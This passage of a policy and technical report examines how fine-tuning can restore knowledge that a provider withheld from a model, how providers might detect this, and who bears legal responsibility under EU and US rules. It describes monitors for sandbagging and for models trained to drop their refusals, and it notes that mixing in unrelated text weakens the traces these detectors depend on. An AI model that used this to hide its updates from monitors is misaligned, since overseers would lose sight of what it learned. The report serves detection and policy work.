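Liu and colleagues guarantee that rounding the updated weights with the original scales recovers the released weights exactly. They checked every weight they had constrained and found that, in each of two long sequences of updates, one weight did not round back to its released value. An operator can also undo an update completely by removing the separate file.

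They do not guarantee that the updated model behaves like the released one, and they state that the release's validation does not carry over. One of their reasons for updating a deployed model is "a changed policy", which is institutional knowledge. A manufacturer could use the method to teach its assistant the whole approval process without changing a single bit of the certified file. An inspector who compared only that file with the original would find no difference, because the new knowledge would be in a separate file.

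The room in the cells runs out. In sequences of updates to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each task left 78–85% of the room for the next. Liu and colleagues estimate that such a model could learn 2.3 to 3.4 times as much in total as it learned from the first task. Rounding the updated weights to new stored values restores the room, but it creates a new release, which they say the operator should declare and test. It also lowered scores on general tests by an average of 0.8 points.

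### Forgetting doesn't keep new knowledge out

Models that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues used their method, SEAL, to update a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though its performance never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that rejects or scales down any update that would make the model forget too much. This check protects old knowledge but doesn't prevent the model from learning a new subject.

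Forgetting would also protect a restriction to some extent, by erasing what the assistant picked up from old tickets. In one of Liu and colleagues' sequences, a model kept only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task after five later updates, but it kept 84.8% when each later update included a sample of the earlier material. A company provides this kind of rehearsal unintentionally, because the same rules come up in its documents every week.

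A model's ignorance of a subject also doesn't make the subject harder to teach. When Liu and colleagues taught a model eight software libraries, its scores rose by about 10.7 percentage points on the libraries it knew least about and by only 2.7 on the one it already knew best. The model was unfamiliar with those libraries by chance, though, and a whole missing field could be harder to learn, as the experiments on filtered models suggest.

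Later training can even weaken a restriction by making a model forget its refusals or by undoing its unlearning. A filtered model has neither to lose, but it can still accumulate knowledge from whatever its owner repeats. After a year of weekly updates, the manufacturer's assistant might have forgotten how a single export licence worked in February but still know that large orders go to the treasurer.

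## Can a provider prevent or detect the return of withheld knowledge?

A provider that hosts the training can screen the customer's data, limit how the update changes the model, and test the result. None of these would reliably keep a company's approval rules out of a model trained on that company's own documents. Testing is the most useful, because the provider knows which subject it withheld and can ask the model about it. A provider can also keep the knowledge in a removable module and switch it on for approved customers, who then have less reason to retrain the model. A customer that holds the weights can ignore all of these controls.

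### Screening the data

Weapons knowledge is fairly easy to spot in a factory's files. Very few repair tickets will name a pathogen, and one that does is unusual enough that somebody will read it. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed only about 8% of their pretraining documents. A similar filter for the words "supplier", "invoice", "manager" and "approve" would remove most of the manufacturer's contracts and orders and many of its tickets.

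Suppose it flagged 8,000 of 20,000 tickets. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than three working weeks. A flag wouldn't show that a ticket was improper, because the manufacturer is entitled to mention its suppliers. The reviewer would have to judge how much a model could learn about purchasing from each ticket, which is usually very little.

A model can also learn a rule from business data when no document states it. Suppose the manufacturer deletes every sentence about approvals and uploads only its order history, in which each row lists a part, a price, a supplier and the approver's job title. If buyers approved everything up to €50,000 and the treasurer approved everything above it, the rows together imply the approval rule.

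Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can make this kind of inference, because it would undermine attempts to censor training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The dataset covered five unnamed places, with about 5,000 examples of each. No example named the hidden city, yet the model could often say that it was Paris, which country it was in and what people ate there.

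In another of their experiments, which is closer to the order history, models trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could often write out the definition of f, although they failed on some functions. An approval threshold is also a simple function, with a price as input and a job title as output.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt, and the model did worse than after fine-tuning. A provider therefore can't rely on showing a model a sample of the data and asking what it implies. The researchers call the ability to infer this through fine-tuning unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so current models may be better still.

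How far this applies depends on how the provider restricted the model. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to work out from the distances which city was meant. A model restricted by refusal training could likewise recognise the treasurer's role from the order history and fill in the rest from memory. A model whose training data was filtered could learn that "treasurer" goes with large amounts, but it would have no stored explanation for the link.

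Later studies have found other ways that models learn more from training data than it explicitly says. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century in other ways too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from a source when their other training data supports it. The assistant might therefore learn more from the handbook if it is also trained on an order history that agrees with the handbook, and a screen that checks documents one at a time would miss this effect.

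A customer can also disguise material to get it past a screen. Screening is more useful when someone tries to restore a whole field of knowledge, because a provider would easily notice an upload of a law library or a shelf of business textbooks.

### Limiting what the update can change

Hosted services already limit most customers to adapters, but even the smallest adapter could store the manufacturer's handbook many times over. A provider could instead offer only reinforcement fine-tuning, since scores carry far less information than documents. The manufacturer could then no longer train its assistant on the handbook, but the assistant could still learn whatever habits earn high scores, such as sending large orders to the treasurer.

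Limiting how far each weight may move doesn't work by itself either. Liu and colleagues kept every weight inside its rounding interval and still wrote 83–99% of a set of facts into the model.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from a behaviour they want to preserve and calculate how much room the weights have:

1. The developer picks a test and the lowest acceptable score.
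2. An algorithm searches for a range for each weight, as wide as possible, such that every combination of values inside the ranges passes the test.
3. The customer trains the model by any method on any data.
4. The developer moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

The condition in the second step is

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

T is the set of all permitted weights. The function φ measures failure on a question x with correct answer y, and δ is the highest average failure the developer will accept. If φ is one minus accuracy and δ is 0.1, the updated model must keep at least 90% accuracy. The guarantee holds even if someone chooses the new data to try to break it.

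The average in this condition covers all questions of a certain kind, while the developer has only a sample of N. To be right with probability 1 − β, the developer has to leave a margin of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.039, so the algorithm would have to show at least 93.9% accuracy on the sample, throughout the permitted ranges, to guarantee 90% in general.

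This method limits how much performance a model loses on an earlier task, but it doesn't limit what the model learns. An assistant could therefore keep its full score in engineering while learning the whole approval process. In principle, a provider could use the method to limit learning by letting φ be the share of procurement questions the model answers correctly and requiring φ to stay below, say, 30%. The definition allows this, but the experiments only test whether a model keeps its old abilities. The guarantee would also cover only questions like those in the sample.

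The method is also far from ready for use on a whole language model. It calculates the worst possible output layer by layer, and this calculation becomes more pessimistic in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. In the language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only a single layer on top of the fixed outputs of existing models, to detect hate speech and to label texts in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. For a chat model with dozens of layers, the permitted ranges might be too narrow for the manufacturer to teach it anything about repairs.

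### Closed-book examinations

The most direct check is to ask the model the same questions about the withheld subject before and after training, with no documents in the prompt. The test has to be fairly long. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between two separate scores is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

At scores near 30%, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 6.5 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.0 with 1,000. A rise of 5 points would be distinguishable from chance variation only in the longer test.

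The choice of questions matters more. A general examination in company law would not reveal that the assistant had learned about the €50,000 limit. The provider has never seen the manufacturer's rules, but if it hosts the training, it has the manufacturer's files and can have another model write questions from them. Some questions should require the assistant to use a rule without being reminded of it. For example, the provider could connect the assistant to a simulated purchasing system, ask it to order €60,000 worth of bearings by Friday, and see whether it contacts the treasurer or splits the order.

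A model may also know more than its answers show, as in the unlearning experiments. The provider could briefly train copies of the original and updated models on the same procurement text, then test them again. If the updated one improves much faster, the customer's training probably taught it something the first test missed.

Questioning works badly when the examiner doesn't know what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave an AI agent 50 chances to question a fine-tuned model and its original. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 39% of models and specific details for only 1%. A provider has a big advantage over this agent because it knows which subject it withheld, but it would still need luck to discover a local practice it had never heard of.

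### Reading what an update taught

Researchers have therefore looked for traces of the training inside the model. Minder and colleagues ran the original and updated versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of random web text and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, this produced words like "culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to food. Adding the average differences to the updated model's activations as it wrote also made its text resemble the training data.

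Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. For each token v, they calculate

Δ(v) = score in the updated model − score in the original

With their suggested settings, they do this at 30,000 positions in ordinary text, list the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and count which tokens appear on the most lists. For the manufacturer's assistant, "treasurer" might come near the top. The choice of text affects the result. Spanish text revealed a hidden preference that applied only to answers in Spanish, so a provider looking for knowledge of procurement should probably include some contracts.

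Another approach trains the model to describe its own update. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 8,860 small updates, each from 100 invented news stories about a single event. They then trained an adapter on all but 100 of these updates to give the headline behind each update's stories, which the stories never stated. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the same for behaviours, such as playing down fire risks.

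Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitor the model while people use it. They break the change in each weight matrix into separate directions:

W_updated − W_original = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

A large σᵢ marks a direction in which training changed the matrix a lot. For each monitored matrix, the method keeps the directions with the 20 largest σᵢ and flags any request that pushes the model's activations unusually far along one of them.

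| Method | Tested on | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | 33 models with narrow fine-tuning | An agent found the broad subject for 91% and details for 30% | Agents failed when half the training data was unrelated text |
| Token scores (Kocher and colleagues) | A model with 52 hidden biases | Words related to at least a third of the biases | Gives a list of words, not the rules behind them |
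| Description of new knowledge (Goel and colleagues) | 100 updates from news stories | Summaries scored 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5 | Scores of about 1.1 to 1.25 on a kind of update the adapter had not trained on |
| Description of new behaviour (Shenoy and colleagues) | 56 models trained to hide a behaviour | An agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool | False reports of one behaviour in 15.8% of answers |
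| Directions in the weights (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Questions to three models about unlearned topics | Flagged 36% to 95%, with few false alarms | Detection varied widely between models |

The weakness in the first row is serious because companies often mix general text into their training data to limit forgetting, and Nova Forge offers this as a feature. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in even one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the traces. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Comparing token scores was more robust, and it beat their method even with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text.

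The handbook would probably leave clearer traces than the tickets. Of the 33 models, 20 were trained on synthetic documents about a few false facts. These documents are much like a handbook that another model has rewritten hundreds of times. A year of tickets would leave more mixed traces, because it covers machines, software and deliveries as well as approvals. Another version of Kocher and colleagues' method sorts the words into topics, and it separated baking from programming in a model trained on both.

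Of the five experiments, the news experiment most resembles detecting institutional knowledge, because the adapter had to report what a model had learned about an event. But each update concerned only one event, while the handbook might contain 4,000 rules and details. Performance also collapsed on unfamiliar kinds of update, which suggests that a provider would have to train its own adapter, perhaps on updates made from the handbooks of invented companies.

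Adapters that report behaviours generalise better. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. When a second model summarised its reports, it also identified 7 of 9 models that had learned from disguised data to stop refusing harmful requests. The rate of correct reports rose with model size, from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion, so the method may suit large commercial models.

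False reports are the main difficulty. The 15.8% in the table comes from a check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that did it and in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. A single report therefore only roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

Other researchers train a separate model to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and Chua, 2025) reports that such a model can recover biographical facts that fine-tuning added to the other model, even when the input doesn't mention them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that current versions hallucinate, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that they describe the activations faithfully.

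*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained to describe activations in enough detail for a second network to reconstruct them. When applied to models trained to conceal a secret word, it identified the word for most of them before they had written anything. It detected harmful fine-tuning less well than the leading methods, but better than questioning alone.

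A trace of procurement doesn't prove that the customer has broken any rule. Even a repair assistant trained on carefully chosen tickets would probably show a raised score for "supplier". The provider can use these methods to choose what to test, and then test how much the model can do with the knowledge.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable module

A provider could reduce the demand for retraining by supplying the missing knowledge itself, in a part of the model that it can switch off. Roland and colleagues developed a way to do this during pretraining, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It changes the MLP block in each layer:

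1. The developer labels the training text as general or as belonging to one of the restricted subjects, and adds a small extra module to each block for every subject.
2. When the model trains on a restricted subject, the shared part and that subject's module both process the text. Training always updates the module, but it updates the shared part only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment).
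3. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the shared part. Occasionally it also switches on a random module, so that the shared part learns to work with or without one.
4. When the model is in use, the developer switches on the modules that a customer may have and switches off or deletes the rest.

The output of a block is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

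E₁ is the shared part, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. A developer can also set m between 0 and 1, and in one test the withheld ability came back gradually as m increased.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a subject's module turned off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and with the module on, it did about as well as a model trained on the subject normally. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much compute.

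Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and performance on the withheld subjects fell further below an ordinary model's as the models got larger. However, they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model scored unexpectedly high on the subject they left switched on, which they attribute to their training settings.

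Roland and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could bring a missing subject back, using 512 passages with a total of about 0.5 million tokens. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. But the passages total only about four times the length of the manufacturer's handbook, and rewriting the handbook at 350 times its length would produce about 90 times as much text as the test used. They say the test represents a limited adversary, and they expect more data to partly restore the subject even in filtered models.

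GRAM's clearest advantage appears when the labels are incomplete, as they surely would be for institutional knowledge. With half of the labels missing, the GRAM model with its modules off did as well on the withheld subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. A filter lets unlabelled text on a restricted subject into the training data as general text. GRAM trains the shared part and all the modules on unlabelled text, and Roland and colleagues think that a module already specialised in a subject absorbs most of the text's information about it. They have not confirmed this explanation, and the shared part still retains a lot of knowledge about the withheld subjects.

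LoRA adapters are a simpler alternative. The developer trains a model on general text only, then trains one adapter for each restricted subject. With complete labels, the adapters worked about as well as GRAM. With half the labels missing, they were no better than filtering. They also interfered with one another when several were on at once, which would be a drawback for a deployer that needs contract law and procurement together.

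With either method, the manufacturer could get a general procurement module from the provider and keep its own rules in the prompt. The provider could switch the module on for purchasing and off for writing control code. If the manufacturer also wanted to train on its handbook, the provider could freeze the shared part and train only the module or a separate adapter. Switching off the module or adapter trained this way would remove everything the model had learned from the handbook.

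Institutions would be harder to separate out than any of these four subjects, because each of the four made up only about 0.25% of the training text in the main experiment, while contracts, offices and prices turn up almost everywhere. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the instruction tuning that would turn such a model into an assistant.

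### When the customer holds the weights

A customer that trains a downloaded model on its own machines can skip data screening, ignore limits on adapters, choose any training objective and leave out the step that moves weights back into their permitted ranges. A monitor that flags unusual requests works only if the customer chooses to run it.

Examinations and reading methods still work if an inspector can obtain the updated model. The inspector can question it, compare its token scores with those of the released version, and check whether each weight is still within the range the provider certified. But the customer has to hand over everything it uses, including any separate adapter or update file like those Liu and colleagues' method produces.

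The weights offer no protection except the absence of the knowledge. A provider can filter the subject out of the training data or, as Roland and colleagues suggest for open weights, delete a GRAM module before releasing the model. Suppression during pretraining can make the subject slower to relearn. These measures increase the training a customer needs to restore the knowledge, but by the earlier estimate the manufacturer could rewrite its handbook and train an 8-billion-parameter model on the result for about $50. A filtered model would also need training on some background material. The provider would have no way to detect any of this training.

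## Who is responsible for a model after a customer has retrained it?

In the European Union, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model will rarely become legally responsible for the model. The AI Act places most duties for a model on its provider. The European Commission expects a customer to become the provider only if retraining uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Restoring a withheld subject can take thousands of times less computing than that. Other duties apply when a company uses an AI system for a high-risk purpose such as hiring, but these depend mainly on the use rather than on what the company has taught the model.

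### The one-third threshold

The AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't say how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. In principle, a modifier becomes the provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a practical sign of such a change, the Commission uses

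C_modification > ⅓ · C_original

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

The threshold is relative because training on the same text takes more operations in a larger model. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects that more will as companies spend more on them.

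A company that crosses the threshold must document its modification, summarise the training data it added and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks. The Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026. So far its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

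The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may revise the threshold. In 2026 the AI Office published further answers to companies' questions. According to CADE, these answers base a modifier's duties on the extent of the modification and on who controls the resulting system. CADE reports no new figure for the threshold.

When a customer uses a hosted fine-tuning service, the Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider made the modification. An important factor is who controls the weights. If it decides the provider did, the update is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider has to keep its documentation up to date. A provider that hosts training to enforce a restriction may therefore also keep legal responsibility for the result.

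### How far below the threshold an update can stay

Glarou and Jaggi's largest model has 1.03 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.6 billion in total. Full fine-tuning takes about as many operations per token as pretraining, so a third of the original computing corresponds to about 6.9 billion tokens. The model with the most durable restriction caught up after 2.09 million tokens.

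The table compares this with cases from earlier sections. The last two rows assume a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Update | Share of original training compute | Times below the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, after document filtering (1.03 billion parameters) | 0.0005% | About 70,000 |
| Medicine, after filtering and suppression (1.03 billion) | 0.010% | About 3,300 |
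| Biology papers used by O'Brien and colleagues (6.9 billion) | 0.055% | About 600 |
| Manufacturer's handbook, expanded 4,000 times, two passes with an adapter | 0.005% | About 7,200 |
| 520 billion tokens of legal text, full fine-tuning | 3.5% | About 10 |

The last row is for the amount of text used to train the larger SaulLM legal models. A company could therefore train a model on a whole field of law with only a tenth of the computing that would normally make it the provider.

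The Commission's rules for counting computing lower some of these totals further. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to changing the weights, so it leaves out the computing another model uses to rewrite the handbook. For a model with systemic risk, it counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, but not the computing used to train a teacher model for distillation. The manufacturer could therefore draw on knowledge from a teacher that took a great deal of computing to train, and none of that computing would appear in the total.

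The medical figures come from one small model and use an easy measure of recovery, how well the model predicts medical papers. The model is also too small for the rule to apply in practice, because its training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations and the Commission generally expects a general-purpose model to have used more than 10²³. Institutional knowledge might take much more training to restore than medicine did by this measure, but an update a hundred times as large as the one after suppression would still be only about 3% of the threshold.

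A regulator could still argue that restoring a withheld subject significantly changes a model's capabilities, which is the Commission's underlying test. An assistant that gains the ability to arrange a purchase seems to meet that test. But the Commission chose the compute threshold to spare companies this kind of argument, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### High-risk uses

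The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning the products companies build around models. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, lists three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system. A company can put its name on one, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The high-risk purposes include uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure, but not normally ordering bearings. The manufacturer could therefore train its assistant on the whole handbook without triggering this rule. If it used the original assistant to rank technicians for promotion, the rule would apply, and it would need to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, manage its risks and arrange human oversight.

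These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

Lawyers disagree about how easily a company changes a system's purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that an HR department becomes a provider as soon as it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds the answer less clear when staff rank candidates themselves and use a general assistant only to summarise or compare CVs. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. In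 June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

Schnurr also points out that the rule fits autonomous agents poorly, because it assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant learns from support tickets who approves overtime, and starts recommending which technicians should get overtime. The assistant is now managing staff, although nobody decided to use it for that.

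Retraining a system that is already high-risk can count as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act or changes the assessed purpose. The Act exempts changes from continual learning if the provider planned them and covered them in the original assessment. A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by describing its planned updates broadly. But it could also use the assessment to protect a restriction, by stating a maximum score on questions about the withheld subject. A model that exceeded this score after retraining would then have changed in a way the provider had not planned.

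### What contracts and licences allow

Below the one-third threshold, the Act leaves it unclear whether the original provider, the modifier or both are responsible for the modified model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. The two companies can settle part of this in a contract.

The familiar terms, such as the bans on training competing models described earlier, protect other interests and don't bar a customer from restoring withheld knowledge. The Apache 2.0 licence, under which Mistral released Mistral Small 4, lets anyone modify the model and requires a notice of the changes only if they pass the modified files on. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is stricter. Its use policy forbids practising law or finance without the necessary authorisation, but it doesn't forbid training the model on either subject.

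A provider of a restricted model could write such a ban into its licence, but in the EU the model would probably no longer count as open source, because the Commission requires an open-source licence to let anyone alter the model without restrictions. The provider would then have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer that can afford to train a general-purpose model may find these duties acceptable. Providers of models with systemic risk have these duties anyway, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover such models.

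The Commission lets open-source licences include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. A provider might be able to bar customers from letting the model make payments unsupervised, while still letting them train it on accounting. The provider would have to show that such payments posed a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, which would be difficult for routine purchases.

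A contract for hosted training could also list the subjects a customer may train on, require an examination after each update, and make the customer hand over any separate adapter or update file. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that the parties can test whether a harmful answer came from the original or from the customer's changes. They also recommend that the provider test the base model in general use and that the customer test its own version in the setting where it will be used.

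On liability to people outside the contract, Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It entitles people to compensation for injury and some kinds of property damage, so a supplier who lost money because the assistant split an order would have to rely on other law.

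### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any fine-tuning they do themselves. These developers have to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified version. A customer that fine-tunes someone else's model is covered only if its own training exceeds the same threshold. The most compute-intensive version of the manufacturer's handbook training would use about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about one three-millionth of that threshold.

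*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) groups California's law with one from New York as rules that focus on how leading developers build and release models. Congress had not passed an equivalent federal law by early December 2026, although bills were pending. A federal law that copied California's definition would not cover the manufacturer either.

### Should a small modifier have more duties?

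Rules of this kind depend on the developer finding a model's dangerous abilities before anyone else uses it. Goemans and colleagues argue that these rules will work less well as models gain more of their abilities after release. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from the base model, such as letting a model reason for longer, giving it better tools, fine-tuning it for a narrow use and combining it with data that its developer never had. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. If a small dataset can do that, the amount of compute used in an update is a poor guide to its effect.

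A restricted model is an unusually clear case, because its provider may rely on tests showing what knowledge the model lacks on release day. The paper suggests asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. For the engineering assistant, this would mean testing it both as sold and after someone had spent a few hundred dollars training it on procurement.

The paper considers the objection that the base model still limits what any later improvement can achieve. It replies that rules for developers remain necessary but need support from other rules, because cheaper improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if some duties moved to its customers. But they think that most products built on leading models add little to what those models can do, and that requiring all the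 makers of these products to follow leading developers' safety practices may be neither feasible nor useful.

The Commission gives a similar reason for its high threshold. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own, and that small modifications should not create undue burdens. A compute threshold is also easy to apply, while checking whether fine-tuning has changed a model's risks requires statistical tests that a small company may be unable to run.

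Hacker and Holweg accept the one-third threshold but think it is not enough on its own, because even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways. They would add a short review of the likely consequences of each modification. A company would become the provider if the computing used for its modification exceeded the threshold or if the review found a major new risk. They also propose simpler procedures for small firms and a database of models and modifications.

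This review might still miss the return of withheld knowledge. Hacker and Holweg expect that well-curated industrial data will generally raise no major concerns, and the manufacturer's handbook would look like such data. Its reviewers would have no reason to worry about a page on payment approvals unless they knew that the provider had left the subject out, and why. It would help if the provider had to state what it withheld and the customer had to report any training on that subject. This would cost a small company far less than a full risk assessment, though reports from a customer that trains on its own machines would be hard to check.
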